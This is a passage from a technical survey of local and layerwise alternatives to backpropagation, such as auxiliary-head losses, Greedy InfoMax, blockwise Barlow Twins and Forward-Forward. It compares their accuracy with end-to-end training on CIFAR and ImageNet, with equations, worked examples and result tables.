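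These results also call for caution because the experiments used architectures and settings chosen to suit the combined loss, even for the other losses and the end-to-end baseline. Each figure also comes from a single run, and the choice of epoch (one pass over the training data) can make a large difference. The network trained with the similarity loss has an error of 9.34% in the last row, but its error was 5.60% one epoch earlier. The method also worked better on residual networks after their residual connections were removed. These connections are shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output and make very deep networks trainable.

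Similarity matching becomes harder with more classes. In a batch of 128 images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, each image has on average only about one other image from its class, so the target table is nearly uniform. Nøkland and Eidnes therefore drew each batch from at most 20 classes early in training. On VGG8B, the similarity loss alone gave an error of 32.6%, compared with 29.3% for the prediction loss. Combining the two losses still gave the lowest error, 24.1%, compared with 26.2% for end-to-end training.

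They also built a version without any backpropagation. It computes the similarities directly from how much each feature map varies across the image, so no error has to pass back through a trainable layer. The classifier's error is sent back by feedback alignment, and each layer receives a fixed random transformation of the label in place of the label. On VGG8B, the error was 9.80% with the prediction loss, 13.39% with the similarity loss and 9.02% with both. Doubling the network's width reduced the error with both losses to 7.80%. The best earlier result without backpropagation that they knew of was 16.9%, or 12.6% if methods whose feedback weights have the same signs as the forward weights are included.

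*The Price of Locality* (Wu, Liu and Chen, 2026) retests the same losses on smaller convolutional networks, with three random seeds for each result. All the methods used the same optimizer and trained for 200 epochs without data augmentation (random shifts and flips of the training images). The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images classified correctly.

| Method | 3 layers | 6 layers | 9 layers |
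|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 79.26 | 85.30 | 86.12 |
| Prediction loss | 82.45 | 82.73 | 82.74 |
| Similarity loss | 73.06 | 72.61 | 71.85 |
| Combined loss | 82.82 | 82.51 | 82.75 |

Here, adding the similarity loss to the prediction loss makes no measurable difference, and using the similarity loss alone is about ten points worse. These results don't refute those from 2019, because the new networks are narrower, trained for half as long and without augmentation, and use slightly different targets for the similarity loss. They do suggest that the benefit of combining the losses depends on the training set-up. The prediction loss is more accurate than end-to-end training with three layers but less accurate with nine, because end-to-end training improves with depth while the prediction loss's accuracy hardly changes.

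### Giving the head hidden layers

In their ImageNet work, Belilovsky and colleagues kept the plain prediction loss and enlarged the head. They train the network sequentially, and at each step they solve what they call a $k$-hidden-layer auxiliary problem. The new layer $W_j$ takes the frozen output of the layers below, and the head $g$ turns the result into class scores:

$$h_j = \sigma(W_j h_{j-1}), \qquad g(h_j) = \begin{cases} L A h_j & k = 1 \\ L A\, \sigma(V_{k-1} \cdots \sigma(V_1 h_j)) & k > 1 \end{cases}$$

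The matrices $V_1, \ldots, V_{k-1}$ are extra convolutional layers, $A$ averages each feature map within each quarter of the image, and $L$ is a linear classifier. The small network being trained therefore has $k$ hidden layers, the new layer and the $k-1$ layers in the head. Each new layer gets a new head.

With $k = 1$, each layer has to make the classes as linearly separable as it can immediately. With $k = 3$, it only has to produce features that two more layers can turn into a good prediction, so an early layer doesn't need to separate the classes as much. In tests with linear classifiers on frozen layers, a larger $k$ made the classes separable more slowly at first, but more separable in the end.

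Belilovsky and colleagues also proved that adding a layer need not make the training loss worse (the progressive-improvement proposition). The activities $h_j$ after the first $j$ layers are never negative, so if a new layer copies them, $\sigma$ leaves the copy unchanged. The latest head, placed on top of the new layer, then reaches the same loss as before. Training can start from this copy and keep the best weights it finds, so it can't finish with a higher loss. The proposition applies to layers that don't shrink the image.

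The guarantee is weak because it covers only the training images and holds even if the last few layers contribute nothing. A second proposition shows that if every layer comes within a relative error $\epsilon$ of its best greedy solution, then under certain smoothness conditions the output of a $J$-layer network deviates from that of the ideal greedy network by an amount of order $J^2 \epsilon$. This doesn't bound the distance to an end-to-end solution, because the ideal network is also greedy.

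The ImageNet results are more informative than the theory. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct class gets the highest score, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which it gets one of the five highest.

| Network and training | Top-1 (%) | Top-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 trained layers, $k=1$ | 58.1 | 79.7 |
| 8 trained layers, $k=2$ | 65.7 | 86.3 |
| 8 trained layers, $k=3$ | 69.7 | 88.7 |
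| VGG-11, $k=3$ | 67.6 | 88.0 |
| VGG-11, end-to-end | 67.9 | 88.0 |
| AlexNet, end-to-end | 56.5 | 79.1 |
| VGG-13, end-to-end | 69.9 | 89.3 |
| VGG-19, end-to-end | 72.9 | 90.9 |
| ResNet-152, end-to-end | 78.3 | 94.1 |

The network outperformed AlexNet even with linear heads, and it matched VGG-13 when each head had two hidden layers ($k=3$). Averaging the predictions of all the heads, with more weight on the later ones, raised the $k=3$ accuracy to 71.6%.

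The 11.6-point gap between $k=1$ and $k=3$ comes partly from differences in architecture, not only from better training of the eight layers. The last head stays in the finished network, so the $k=3$ network is two hidden layers deeper than the $k=1$ network. It also uses batch normalization, which rescales the activities within each batch, while the $k=1$ network doesn't. On the other hand, the $k=1$ network is twice as wide at the start.

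The two VGG-11 rows give a cleaner comparison because the finished networks have the same architecture and were trained with the same number of epochs. Layerwise training comes within 0.3 points of end-to-end training, but *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* (2026) points out that this required heads with several layers. The much deeper ResNet-152 was already 8.6 points ahead of the best single layerwise network.

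### Why ImageNet was a hard test

Accuracy on small images is a poor predictor of accuracy on ImageNet. Belilovsky and colleagues report that a network with one hidden convolutional layer correctly classified 61% of CIFAR-10 images but only 12.3% of ImageNet images. Their ImageNet result stood out because other alternatives to backpropagation had recently failed on that dataset.

*Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* focused on target propagation, which trains a second set of connections to run each layer approximately in reverse. The method passes the correct output down through these connections to give every layer a target pattern of activity. Each layer then adjusts its weights to bring its activity closer to its target.

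On CIFAR-10, one variant roughly matched backpropagation in a fully connected network. On ImageNet, the best variant reached 1.7% top-1 accuracy and the other two stayed below 1%, compared with 6.9% for feedback alignment and 28.6% for backpropagation on the same architecture. Direct feedback alignment could not run because the random matrices from the output to every neuron did not fit in 16 GB of memory.

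Backpropagation scored only 28.6% under these conditions, partly because Bartunov and colleagues did not let the network share filters across the image. They ruled out sharing because separate neurons in a brain have no known way to keep their weights identical. With sharing restored, backpropagation reached 36.1%. They thought it too early to conclude that target propagation could not work on ImageNet, since deeper networks might need more careful tuning and decades of design choices had favoured backpropagation.

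Layerwise training with heads had easier conditions, with shared filters and exact gradients within each small training problem, so its 58.1% can't be compared directly with 1.7% or 6.9%. Not every departure from backpropagation fails. *Biologically-Plausible Learning Algorithms Can Scale to Large Datasets* tested feedback weights that match the forward weights only in sign, and found that AlexNet and ResNet-18 came close to their backpropagation accuracy on ImageNet.

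### Losses and heads on the same networks

These papers differ in loss, head, network and training schedule, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of any one of these. Sakamoto and Sato separated some of these effects by training three networks on CIFAR-10 with several losses and three head sizes, updating all layers simultaneously. Besides the prediction and similarity losses, they tested a supervised contrastive loss, which falls as each image becomes more similar to others of its class relative to the rest of the batch.

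The table gives test accuracy in per cent. If a head has no layers, the loss acts directly on the activations passed to the next layer. The prediction loss needs at least a linear layer to produce class scores.

| Network | Layers in head | Prediction | Contrastive | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 0 | – | 60.6 | 72.4 |
| VGG11 | 1 | 89.3 | 83.7 | 89.2 |
| VGG11 | 2 | 88.4 | 89.1 | 89.0 |
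| VGG11 | end-to-end | 91.5 | 90.4 | – |
| ResNet18 | 0 | – | 74.0 | 87.8 |
| ResNet18 | 1 | 89.3 | 88.1 | 89.4 |
| ResNet18 | 2 | 89.9 | 92.5 | 91.6 |
| ResNet18 | end-to-end | 93.9 | 95.7 | – |
| ResNet50 | 0 | – | 73.2 | 84.7 |
| ResNet50 | 1 | 89.9 | 88.7 | 91.2 |
| ResNet50 | 2 | 90.4 | 92.0 | 91.3 |
| ResNet50 | end-to-end | 94.7 | 96.3 | – |

The best loss depends on the number of layers in the head. With a one-layer head, the contrastive loss is the worst of the three on every network, but adding a second layer improves it by three to five points and makes it the best on every network. The prediction loss barely benefits from the second layer and gets 0.9 points worse on VGG11. Comparing losses at only one head size can therefore give a misleading ranking.

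No combination of classifier and loss matches the accuracy of end-to-end training. When both methods use the same loss, the smallest gap is 1.3 points, with the contrastive loss on VGG11. The gap for that loss grows to 4.3 points on ResNet50. Gaps tend to be wider on larger networks because end-to-end training benefits more from their size. Moving from VGG11 to ResNet50 adds 3.2 points to end-to-end training with the prediction loss, but only 0.6 points to local training with linear heads. Retraining the upper layers end to end recovered little of the difference, which suggests that the lower layers had already lost useful information.

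### The price of a deeper head

A deeper head brings back some of the problems that local training was supposed to remove. With $k=3$, the error must pass back through two convolutional layers whose weights change during training, so storing activities, weight transport and waiting for the error are all needed again, though only within the head.

AugLocal, a 2024 method, models its heads on later layers of the network. In the version that Wu and colleagues tested on a six-layer network, the heads have five, four, three, two, one and zero layers. Training the six layers therefore takes 15 extra ones, and the error that reaches the first layer passes through as many layers as in backpropagation. The layers are still isolated from one another, but each learns from its own nearly full-length backward pass. AugLocal scored 84.8% on this network, compared with 85.3% for end-to-end training, and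 86.7% on the nine-layer network, compared with 86.1%. The linear heads trained with the prediction loss scored about 82.7% on both.

Making the blocks larger involves the same trade-off. *LocalProp* (Grigore, Georgescu and Ionescu, 2026) pretrained a small twelve-layer vision transformer locally without labels, then trained it with a linear classifier on each block. On CIFAR-10, the model reached 76.7% accuracy with one transformer layer per block and 86.2% with four, close to the 87.3% from training all twelve layers together.

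### Supervised image results in 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent ImageNet results use few, large blocks. *MAN++* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) builds on InfoPro, a local loss that also encourages each block to preserve information about the image. The paper adds heads that use a running average of the next block's weights. The table gives its top-1 accuracy in per cent for three deep residual networks.

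| Network | End-to-end | 2 blocks | 4 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 78.0 | 78.5 | 78.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.4 | 79.2 | 78.7 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.4 | 80.2 | 79.8 |

Local training is slightly ahead in every row. With two blocks, InfoPro alone was 0.2 to 0.3 points better than end-to-end training. With four blocks, it was 0.8 to 1.3 points worse, and adding the borrowed weights closed that gap. However, each block is still a deep network. When ResNet-101 is cut into four blocks, each has about 25 layers, and backpropagation trains the layers within a block together.

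The gap returns when the blocks are smaller. Su and colleagues cut VGG-13 into ten blocks and reached 69.1% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 71.6% for end-to-end training. For CIFAR-10, they cut a 110-layer residual network into 55 blocks of about two layers each. It reached 91.3% with borrowed weights and 86.8% without them, compared with 94.6% for end-to-end training.

Su and colleagues also report that local training matches end-to-end training on vision transformers, but their end-to-end baselines are weak. Their end-to-end accuracy on ImageNet falls from 64.4% for the smallest model to 60.8% for the largest. For the middle size, they reached 62.6%, while Grigore and colleagues give an end-to-end reference figure of 76.9%. Because the baselines were undertrained, the result doesn't show that local training could match a well-trained transformer.

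Simple heads on small blocks do much worse on modern architectures. In experiments by Grigore and colleagues, a transformer with a linear classifier on every layer reached 33.3% accuracy on ImageNet when trained from scratch and 37.1% after local pretraining. ResNet-50 split into 14 blocks reached 47.4% and 55.8% respectively, compared with 76.1% for end-to-end training. Even 55.8% is below the 58.1% that Belilovsky and colleagues obtained in 2019 with linear heads on a wide network of only eight layers. The architecture and training schedule evidently matter a great deal, as well as the head.

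Simple heads also lose more accuracy on harder tasks. Wu and colleagues trained residual networks of 18 to 108 layers with three kinds of supervised local loss, treating each residual unit (two convolutional layers and their shortcut) as a block. On handwritten digits, the best local method matched end-to-end training. On CIFAR-10, it was five to six points behind. With heavier augmentation and regularization, the gap was 8 to 11 points on CIFAR-100 and 11 to 13 points on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. These were single runs, but the gaps on the last three datasets are larger than the roughly two points that Wu and colleagues treat as possible noise.

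## Local objectives that need no classifier

The local losses described so far all compare a block's output with the label, so every block needs the label. They also don't train early blocks to keep information about the image that doesn't help classify it. Self-supervised losses avoid both problems by taking their targets from the data. For example, a block might be trained to predict one part of an image from another. Geoffrey Hinton's Forward-Forward algorithm, published in 2022, also needs no classifier. It trains each layer to be strongly active for correct inputs and weakly active for incorrect ones.

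Self-supervised local training has come within about one point of end-to-end training's accuracy on ImageNet, but with the network divided into only four large blocks. Forward-Forward trains each layer separately, and its best recent results come from versions that add a classifier back.

### Predicting a neighbouring patch

*Putting An End to End-to-End* (Löwe, O'Connor and Veeling, 2019) introduced Greedy InfoMax, which relies on the fact that neighbouring pieces of natural data have a lot in common. Consecutive snippets of speech come from the same speaker, and adjacent patches of a photograph often show the same object. Patches from different photographs usually share much less. A block that can tell a patch's true neighbour from random patches must therefore have learned features of this shared content.

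For images, the method cuts each picture into a 7 × 7 grid of overlapping patches and runs every patch through the network separately. Let $z_t^m$ be the output of block $m$ for patch $t$. The block has to recognize the patch $k$ steps away, which for images means $k$ rows further down. It scores each candidate patch $j$ with a trainable matrix $W_k^m$:

$$f_k^m(z_j^m, z_t^m) = \exp\!\left( (z_j^m)^{\top} W_k^m z_t^m \right).$$

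The local loss is

$$L^m = -\sum_k \mathbb{E}\left[ \log \frac{f_k^m(z_{t+k}^m, z_t^m)}{\sum_{j \in X} f_k^m(z_j^m, z_t^m)} \right],$$

where the set $X$ contains the true patch and a number of others drawn at random, 16 in the image experiments. This has the same form as the cross-entropy loss of a classifier, but the options are patches instead of classes, and the image's layout supplies the right answer. Suppose there are four candidates, and the exponent is 2 for the true patch and 0 for the others. The scores are 7.39, 1, 1 and 1, so the true patch gets a probability of 0.71 and the loss is 0.34. Random guessing would give a loss of 1.39.

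A stop-gradient separates the blocks, and the matrices $W_k^m$ are not needed after training. Löwe and colleagues show that lowering this loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information between a block's output for one patch and its input for a nearby patch. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The loss thus rewards each block only for passing on information that neighbouring patches share.

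The Greedy InfoMax experiments used STL-10, which has few labelled images but many unlabelled ones. A ResNet-50 was split into three blocks, trained without labels, and evaluated with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the frozen output. Greedy InfoMax reached 81.9% accuracy, and end-to-end training with the same loss reached 80.5%. The end-to-end result varied by about three points between runs, so the two are effectively tied. Greedy training did lower accuracy when the same network was trained with a supervised loss on the labelled images, from 71.4% end to end to 65.2%.

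Each of these blocks still contains many layers. In an audio experiment, Löwe and colleagues made each block a single layer. Their small network had five convolutional layers and, on top, a recurrent layer that combines information over time. They trained it on 100 hours of speech and used its output for two tasks, identifying the speaker and identifying the phone (the speech sound). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

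| Training | Speaker | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, end-to-end | 98.9 | 77.7 |
| Supervised, greedy | 98.7 | 73.4 |
| Contrastive, end-to-end | 99.6 | 64.9 |
| Greedy InfoMax | 99.4 | 62.5 |

Greedy training lowers accuracy only slightly in either case. The contrastive objective lowers phone accuracy more, because it favours features that stay constant over a whole recording, such as the speaker's voice. Recognising phones also depends on context. Without the recurrent layer, phone accuracy fell to 50.8%, while speaker accuracy stayed above 99%.

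These successes were on small problems. *LoCo* (2020) made the same cuts in SimCLR, a stronger contrastive method, and found a significant loss in accuracy, which it reduced by letting neighbouring blocks overlap. When Grigore and colleagues reran Greedy InfoMax in 2026, it reached only 3.1% accuracy on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and 18.8% with a small vision transformer. On CIFAR-10 the ResNet did better, reaching 72.2% compared with 42.6% for the transformer. Such inconsistent results may be due as much to tuning as to the method.

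### Barlow Twins in four blocks

The best evidence at scale comes from Siddiqui, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning at Scale*. They used a loss called Barlow Twins, which needs no random patches for comparison. It takes two distorted versions, A and B, of every image in a batch, for example with different crops and colours. The block and its head turn each version into a list of numbers, $z^A$ or $z^B$. The loss starts from the correlation, across the batch, between entry $i$ of one list and entry $j$ of the other:

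$$C_{ij} = \frac{\sum_b z_{b,i}^A \, z_{b,j}^B}{\sqrt{\sum_b (z_{b,i}^A)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_b (z_{b,j}^B)^2}}, \qquad L = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} C_{ij}^2.$$

The first term is smallest when every entry has the same value for both versions of an image, so it favours features that survive the distortions. On its own, this term would allow all the entries to measure the same thing. The second term prevents that by penalizing any correlation between different entries. If a list had two identical entries, the first term would be zero, but the second would be $2\lambda$. The head's output must therefore contain many different features, some of which may be useful to later blocks.

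Siddiqui and colleagues cut a ResNet-50 into four blocks where the image resolution changes, and trained all four simultaneously on ImageNet with the Barlow Twins loss. A linear probe on the last block reached 70.5%, compared with 71.6% for the same network trained end to end. The original *Barlow Twins* (2021) reports 73.2% for this architecture, so the end-to-end baseline was slightly weak. Cutting the network also reduced accuracy only slightly with two other self-supervised losses, SimCLR and VICReg.

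A first version reached 68.8% accuracy. The early blocks have few feature maps (256 in the first), and expanding them to 2,048 before the head raised accuracy to 70.2%. Adding random noise to each block's input gave the last 0.3 points. Neither matching the difficulty of the distortions to the depth of the block nor sending easy images to early blocks helped much.

The four ResNet-50 blocks in this experiment are large, with about 10, 12, 18 and 9 convolutional layers, and each head adds more layers. Most of the remaining accuracy gap comes from the first cut. In sequential training, accuracy rose from 67.1% to 70.1% when the first block came from a network trained end to end and only the others were trained locally. Merging the first two blocks helped about as much. Siddiqui and colleagues infer that the gap would widen with more blocks and that their approach would fail if every layer were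 its own block. They also note that the loss function correlates every output of the head with every other, so it is local to a block but not to a neuron and its neighbours.

### Predicting hidden parts with transformers

Grigore and colleagues went down to single transformer layers in LocalProp. Their label-free stage adapts I-JEPA, a method in which a network sees part of an image and predicts its own internal representation of the rest. Training one layer works as follows:

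1. The method picks the next layer in turn, say layer 5. It chooses one visible region of the image and four target regions.
2. The network processes the visible region up to layer 5. Gradients reach only layer 5 and its head.
3. A second copy of the network, whose weights are a running average of the first copy's, processes the whole image up to the same depth. A stop-gradient keeps this copy out of the training.
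4. The head, a single transformer layer, predicts the second copy's activity at the target positions. The local loss measures the distance between the prediction and that activity.

Layers 6 to 12 don't run during this step. The researchers pretrained the twelve-layer transformer this way on ImageNet for 600 epochs, which is a long schedule.

The features were poor on their own. A linear probe on the frozen network classified 8.3% of ImageNet images and 49.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Pretraining was more useful before local training with labels, raising accuracy by eight points on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet it raised accuracy by only four points, to 37.1%, less than half that of the end-to-end reference. Linear probes at each depth show that accuracy rises quickly across the early layers and little across the later ones, whereas under full backpropagation it keeps rising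 with depth.

LocalProp also has a pruning stage that lets the final output influence lower layers without any gradient. It switches off one attention head (a component of a transformer layer) at a time, measures how much the final loss rises, and removes the heads whose removal raises it least. Removing 22% of the weights reduced ImageNet accuracy to 25.0%, and a further round of local training restored it to 34.8%. A network of the same reduced size trained locally from scratch reached only 21.5%, so the pruned network kept useful features from its earlier training.

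Römer and Dickscheid (2026) found a much smaller gap for video in *Depth-Wise Representation Development Under Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning for Video Vision Transformers*. They cut twelve-layer transformers into blocks of two or three layers, hid 90% of each clip, and trained every block to reconstruct the missing pixels. In linear probes on UCF101, a collection of short clips of human actions, local training came within two points of end-to-end training for the smaller model and four points for the larger one.

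Each head in this experiment has four transformer layers, which makes the heads deeper than the blocks. The dataset is also small, and gaps on small datasets have been poor predictors of gaps on ImageNet. Römer and Dickscheid report the same lack of progress in the upper layers that was seen in LocalProp. In simultaneous training, the reconstruction error often stopped improving after the early blocks, and the later blocks largely preserved the representation they received.

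### Forward-Forward and its goodness score

Forward-Forward replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. The first pass uses a positive example, such as a real image with its correct label, and the second uses a negative example, such as the same image with a wrong label. Each layer is trained to tell the two apart using only the overall strength of its own activity.

Hinton calls this strength the layer's goodness. For a layer with activities $h_1, \ldots, h_d$, it is the sum of their squares:

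$$G(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i^2.$$

Goodness should be above a threshold $\theta$ for positive examples and below it for negative ones. The logistic function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns the distance from the threshold into a probability that the example is positive, and the local loss for a positive example $x^+$ and a negative example $x^-$ is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(G(x^+) - \theta\big) - \log \sigma\big(\theta - G(x^-)\big).$$

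Write $p^+$ and $p^-$ for the probabilities $\sigma(G - \theta)$ that the layer assigns to the two examples. Ideally, $p^+$ is 1 and $p^-$ is 0. For a layer of the usual form, where inactive neurons have an activity of zero, gradient descent gives

$$\Delta W = 2\eta\,(1 - p^+)\, h^+ (x^+)^{\top} \;-\; 2\eta\, p^-\, h^- (x^-)^{\top}.$$

Each weight changes by the product of the activities at its two ends, multiplied by a number shared by the whole layer. Positive examples strengthen connections between active neurons, and negative examples weaken them. This update rule makes the algorithm attractive as a model of learning at a synapse.

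The two-neuron layer from the earlier example can illustrate one update. Its weights are

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.25 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Let the positive input be $(1, 2)$, the negative input $(2, 1)$, the threshold 1.5 and the learning rate 0.1. The positive input produces activities of $(1, 0.5)$ and a goodness of 1.25. The negative input produces $(1.25, 0)$, because the second neuron's sum is negative, and a goodness of 1.56. Both are on the wrong side of the threshold, with $p^+ = 0.438$ and $p^- = 0.516$, and the loss is 1.55. The weight change is

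$$\Delta W = 0.112 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - 0.103 \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 1.25 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.145 & 0.096 \\ 0.056 & 0.112 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With the new weights, the positive input has a goodness of 1.71 and the negative input 1.11. Both are now on the correct side of the threshold, and the loss has fallen to 1.11.

Forward-Forward passes no error between layers and has no trained head. But *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* points out that the method in effect trains a series of networks, each with one hidden layer and fixed, equal output weights. In that sense, Forward-Forward still uses a fixed classifier with only two classes, positive and negative.

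### Labels in the input and lengths removed from the output

Because the layer's loss doesn't depend on the class, the label has to be part of the input. In Hinton's experiments on handwritten digits, the first ten pixels of each image encode the label. A positive example has the right pixel switched on and a negative example has a wrong one, so a layer can separate them only by detecting whether the label fits the image. To classify a new image, the network runs once with each of the ten labels and picks the one with the highest total goodness. With 1,000 classes, this would take 1,000 runs per image. Forward-Forward can also train without labels, using corrupted or blended images as negatives, but it then needs a separate classifier at the end.

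Between layers, the method rescales the activities to a fixed length. The squared length of a layer's activity is its goodness, so if the layer passed the length on, the next layer could tell positive inputs from negative ones by copying its input. In the example, the updated layer's activity has a length of 1.31 for the positive input and 1.06 for the negative one. Rescaling removes that difference and leaves only the relative activity of the neurons, so the next layer has to learn new features from it.

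Giannitrapani and Frezza (2026), in *Gauge-Fixing the Forward-Forward Objective*, show that rescaling to a fixed length of 1 makes goodness in deep layers collapse as the layers get wider, because the same total squared activity is spread over more neurons. The length should grow with the square root of the number of neurons, so that the average stays the same.

They also explain when a sum of squares is the right score. Suppose that a layer's values before the nonlinearity, $z$, follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with the same variance in every direction, and that this variance is $\sigma_+^2$ for positive examples and a smaller $\sigma_-^2$ for negative ones. The best possible test then compares the two likelihoods, and

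$$\log \frac{p(z \mid +)}{p(z \mid -)} = \frac{1}{2}\left( \frac{1}{\sigma_-^2} - \frac{1}{\sigma_+^2} \right) \lVert z \rVert^2 + \text{constant}.$$

Only the sum of squares $\lVert z \rVert^2$ depends on the example, so the layer needs no other information, and the two variances determine the best threshold. In the measured networks, however, positive examples were at most 1.2 times as spread out as negative ones, and most of the variation lay in a few directions, so the plain sum of squares was a poor choice.

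Their replacement rescales the directions so that negative examples vary equally in all of them, then takes the sum of squares. It improved linear-probe accuracy in every configuration they tested, by four to seven points in most, and closed between 16% and 61% of the gap to end-to-end training. It also stopped layers from reducing their loss just by growing their weights. This can happen in a common variant of the loss that depends only on the difference between positive and negative goodness, because doubling all the weights multiplies that difference by four without separating the examples any better. Hinton's fixed threshold also largely stops this growth, but Giannitrapani and Frezza found that it did not improve accuracy.

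The threshold also needs tuning. Gandhi, Gala and colleagues (2023) found in *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* that a good threshold schedule changed the test error by up to 8%.

### How the classifier came back

Hinton's original algorithm reached about 59% accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* (Chen, 2026) reports that convolutional versions reached 78% in 2024 and nearly 89% in 2025, and that its own version reached 91.8%. However, the later methods differ from Hinton's in an important way.

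Each of Chen's convolutional layers squares its activities, averages them within regions of the image, and passes the averages to a fixed random head like the one Mostafa and colleagues used in 2017. The layers don't compare positive and negative examples. Other recent versions also train each layer with cross-entropy on the true label.

Measurements by Chen suggest why this helps. Identifying one of ten equally likely classes takes 3.3 bits of information. In the trained network, a layer's total goodness carried about 0.24 bits about the class, while the list of regional values carried between 1.1 and 2.5 bits. The total therefore leaves out most of the class information in the regional values.

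### Synthetic tasks and real photographs

Chen used this stronger version to test how far Forward-Forward can scale. In the first test, which was synthetic, a small random network assigned labels to random inputs, and other networks had to learn them. Chen compared Forward-Forward with an end-to-end network of the same depth that also had a classifier on every layer. Forward-Forward was 0.2 points behind with five classes and 2.0 points ahead with 50.

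The pattern reversed on photographs, where Forward-Forward was 2.4 points behind the matched end-to-end network on CIFAR-10 and 5.9 points behind on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10. A second random seed gave nearly the same gaps. Chen's explanation is that adding classes to the synthetic task mainly adds outputs, while adding classes of photographs also requires the network to notice finer differences between them.

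CIFAR-100 allows a partial check because its images have both 100 fine labels and 20 coarse ones. After 50 epochs, the gap was 11.4 points with the fine labels and 8.0 with the coarse ones. This difference is in the expected direction, but both runs were still improving, and the fine-label gap later shrank by more than 3.4 points. The matched networks differ in their heads and losses as well as in whether gradients cross between layers, so the gap can't be attributed to local training alone.

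On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Chen's version reached 49.4%. Jiang, Al-Hashimi and Xu (2026) soon reached 73.0% in *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning*, using a 16-layer network with no backpropagation between its layer-wise blocks. The limit in Chen's experiments therefore does not apply to the whole family of methods.

Jiang and colleagues argue that squaring each feature map separately discards information about which features occur together. Suppose one feature map detects stripes, another detects fur, and each image has two locations. In the first image, both features have an activation of 1 at the first location. In the second image, stripes have an activation of 1 at the first location and fur has an activation of 1 at the second. All other activations are 0. Each map has a sum of squares of 1 in both images, so the usual goodness is the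 same for both. Adding the maps before squaring gives $2^2 + 0^2 = 4$ for the first image and $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$ for the second.

Their goodness includes many such mixtures with trainable weights, measured at two spatial scales. On ImageNet-100, the mixtures alone raised accuracy from 64.9% to 67.2%, the two scales alone raised it to 68.6%, and both together raised it to 71.6%. The rest of the gain came from a small trained correction between groups of layers. Each layer also has a trained linear classifier that turns the goodness values into class scores, so this is effectively local training with classifiers.

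Jiang and colleagues then let gradients cross several layers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Layers per block | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.3 | 73.0 |
| 2 | 50.2 | 78.2 |
| 4 | 54.5 | 84.0 |
| 16 (end-to-end) | 54.2 | 87.6 |

Blocks of four layers recovered three quarters of the gap on ImageNet-100 and closed it on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, the single-layer version beat end-to-end training, 70.8% to 70.2%. But Chen's end-to-end network of similar size reached 73.2%, so the 70.2% baseline could probably have been stronger.

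### Why goodness falls behind with depth

Versions closer to the original goodness do much worse on deep networks. When Wu and colleagues trained residual networks of 18 to 56 layers on CIFAR-10, goodness-based methods reached 31% to 42% accuracy, compared with about 95% for backpropagation. They suggest that moving inputs and collapsing representations cause the gap.

The first is the drawback of simultaneous training mentioned earlier, that a layer's inputs keep changing while the layers below it learn. Let $V_k$ be the average distance between the layers' losses and their best achievable values after $k$ steps. Wu and colleagues prove a bound of the form

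$$V_k \le \left(1 - \frac{\eta \mu}{2}\right)^k V_0 + O\!\left( \frac{e^{2\rho} \beta}{\mu^2} \right),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\mu$ and $\beta$ describe the shape of the losses, and $\rho$ measures how strongly a change in one layer affects the next. The first term shrinks towards zero, but the second stays the same however long training lasts.

The theorem holds only while the weights stay close to their starting values. That is plausible for very wide networks early in training, but Wu and colleagues don't establish it for long training in which the features change substantially. The second term is an upper bound, so the remaining error could be smaller or even zero. In a toy model with 2 to 16 layers, the losses fell quickly for about 1,000 steps, then fell more slowly after reaching a level that depended on depth. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it.

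Results from self-supervised training are evidence against moving inputs as a general explanation. Sequential training, which stops the inputs from moving by freezing each block before training the next, did worse than simultaneous training, by 2.1 points for Greedy InfoMax and 1.7 for Barlow Twins. Löwe and colleagues suggest that the changing inputs act as a kind of noise that limits overfitting. But those experiments used different losses from Forward-Forward and had only a few large blocks, so moving inputs could still do more damage in a deep stack of Forward-Forward layers.

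The second cause is that different images produce increasingly similar activities in deeper layers. For a plain sum of squares, the gradient with respect to a layer's activity is that activity times a number. If two images produce nearly the same activity, they also produce nearly the same correction, apart from its size and sign, so the layer has no signal to separate them. Under backpropagation, the two images can still receive different errors from the output if they belong to different classes. The formal proof of collapse assumes that every layer's weights are drawn independently from one distribution, which isn't true of a trained network, so the experiments are better evidence.

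In the most informative study, Wu and colleagues divided a twelve-layer convolutional network into blocks of different sizes and trained each version with a Forward-Forward loss. They also measured the effective number of independent directions in the layers' error signals.

| Blocks × layers per block | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Effective error directions |
|---|---|---|
| 12 × 1 | 53.0 | 2.2 |
| 6 × 2 | 58.1 | 5.1 |
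| 4 × 3 | 67.6 | 4.9 |
| 3 × 4 | 72.2 | 5.1 |
| 2 × 6 | 76.2 | 7.6 |
| 1 × 12 | 78.7 | 8.0 |
| Ordinary backpropagation | 85.7 | 31.7 |

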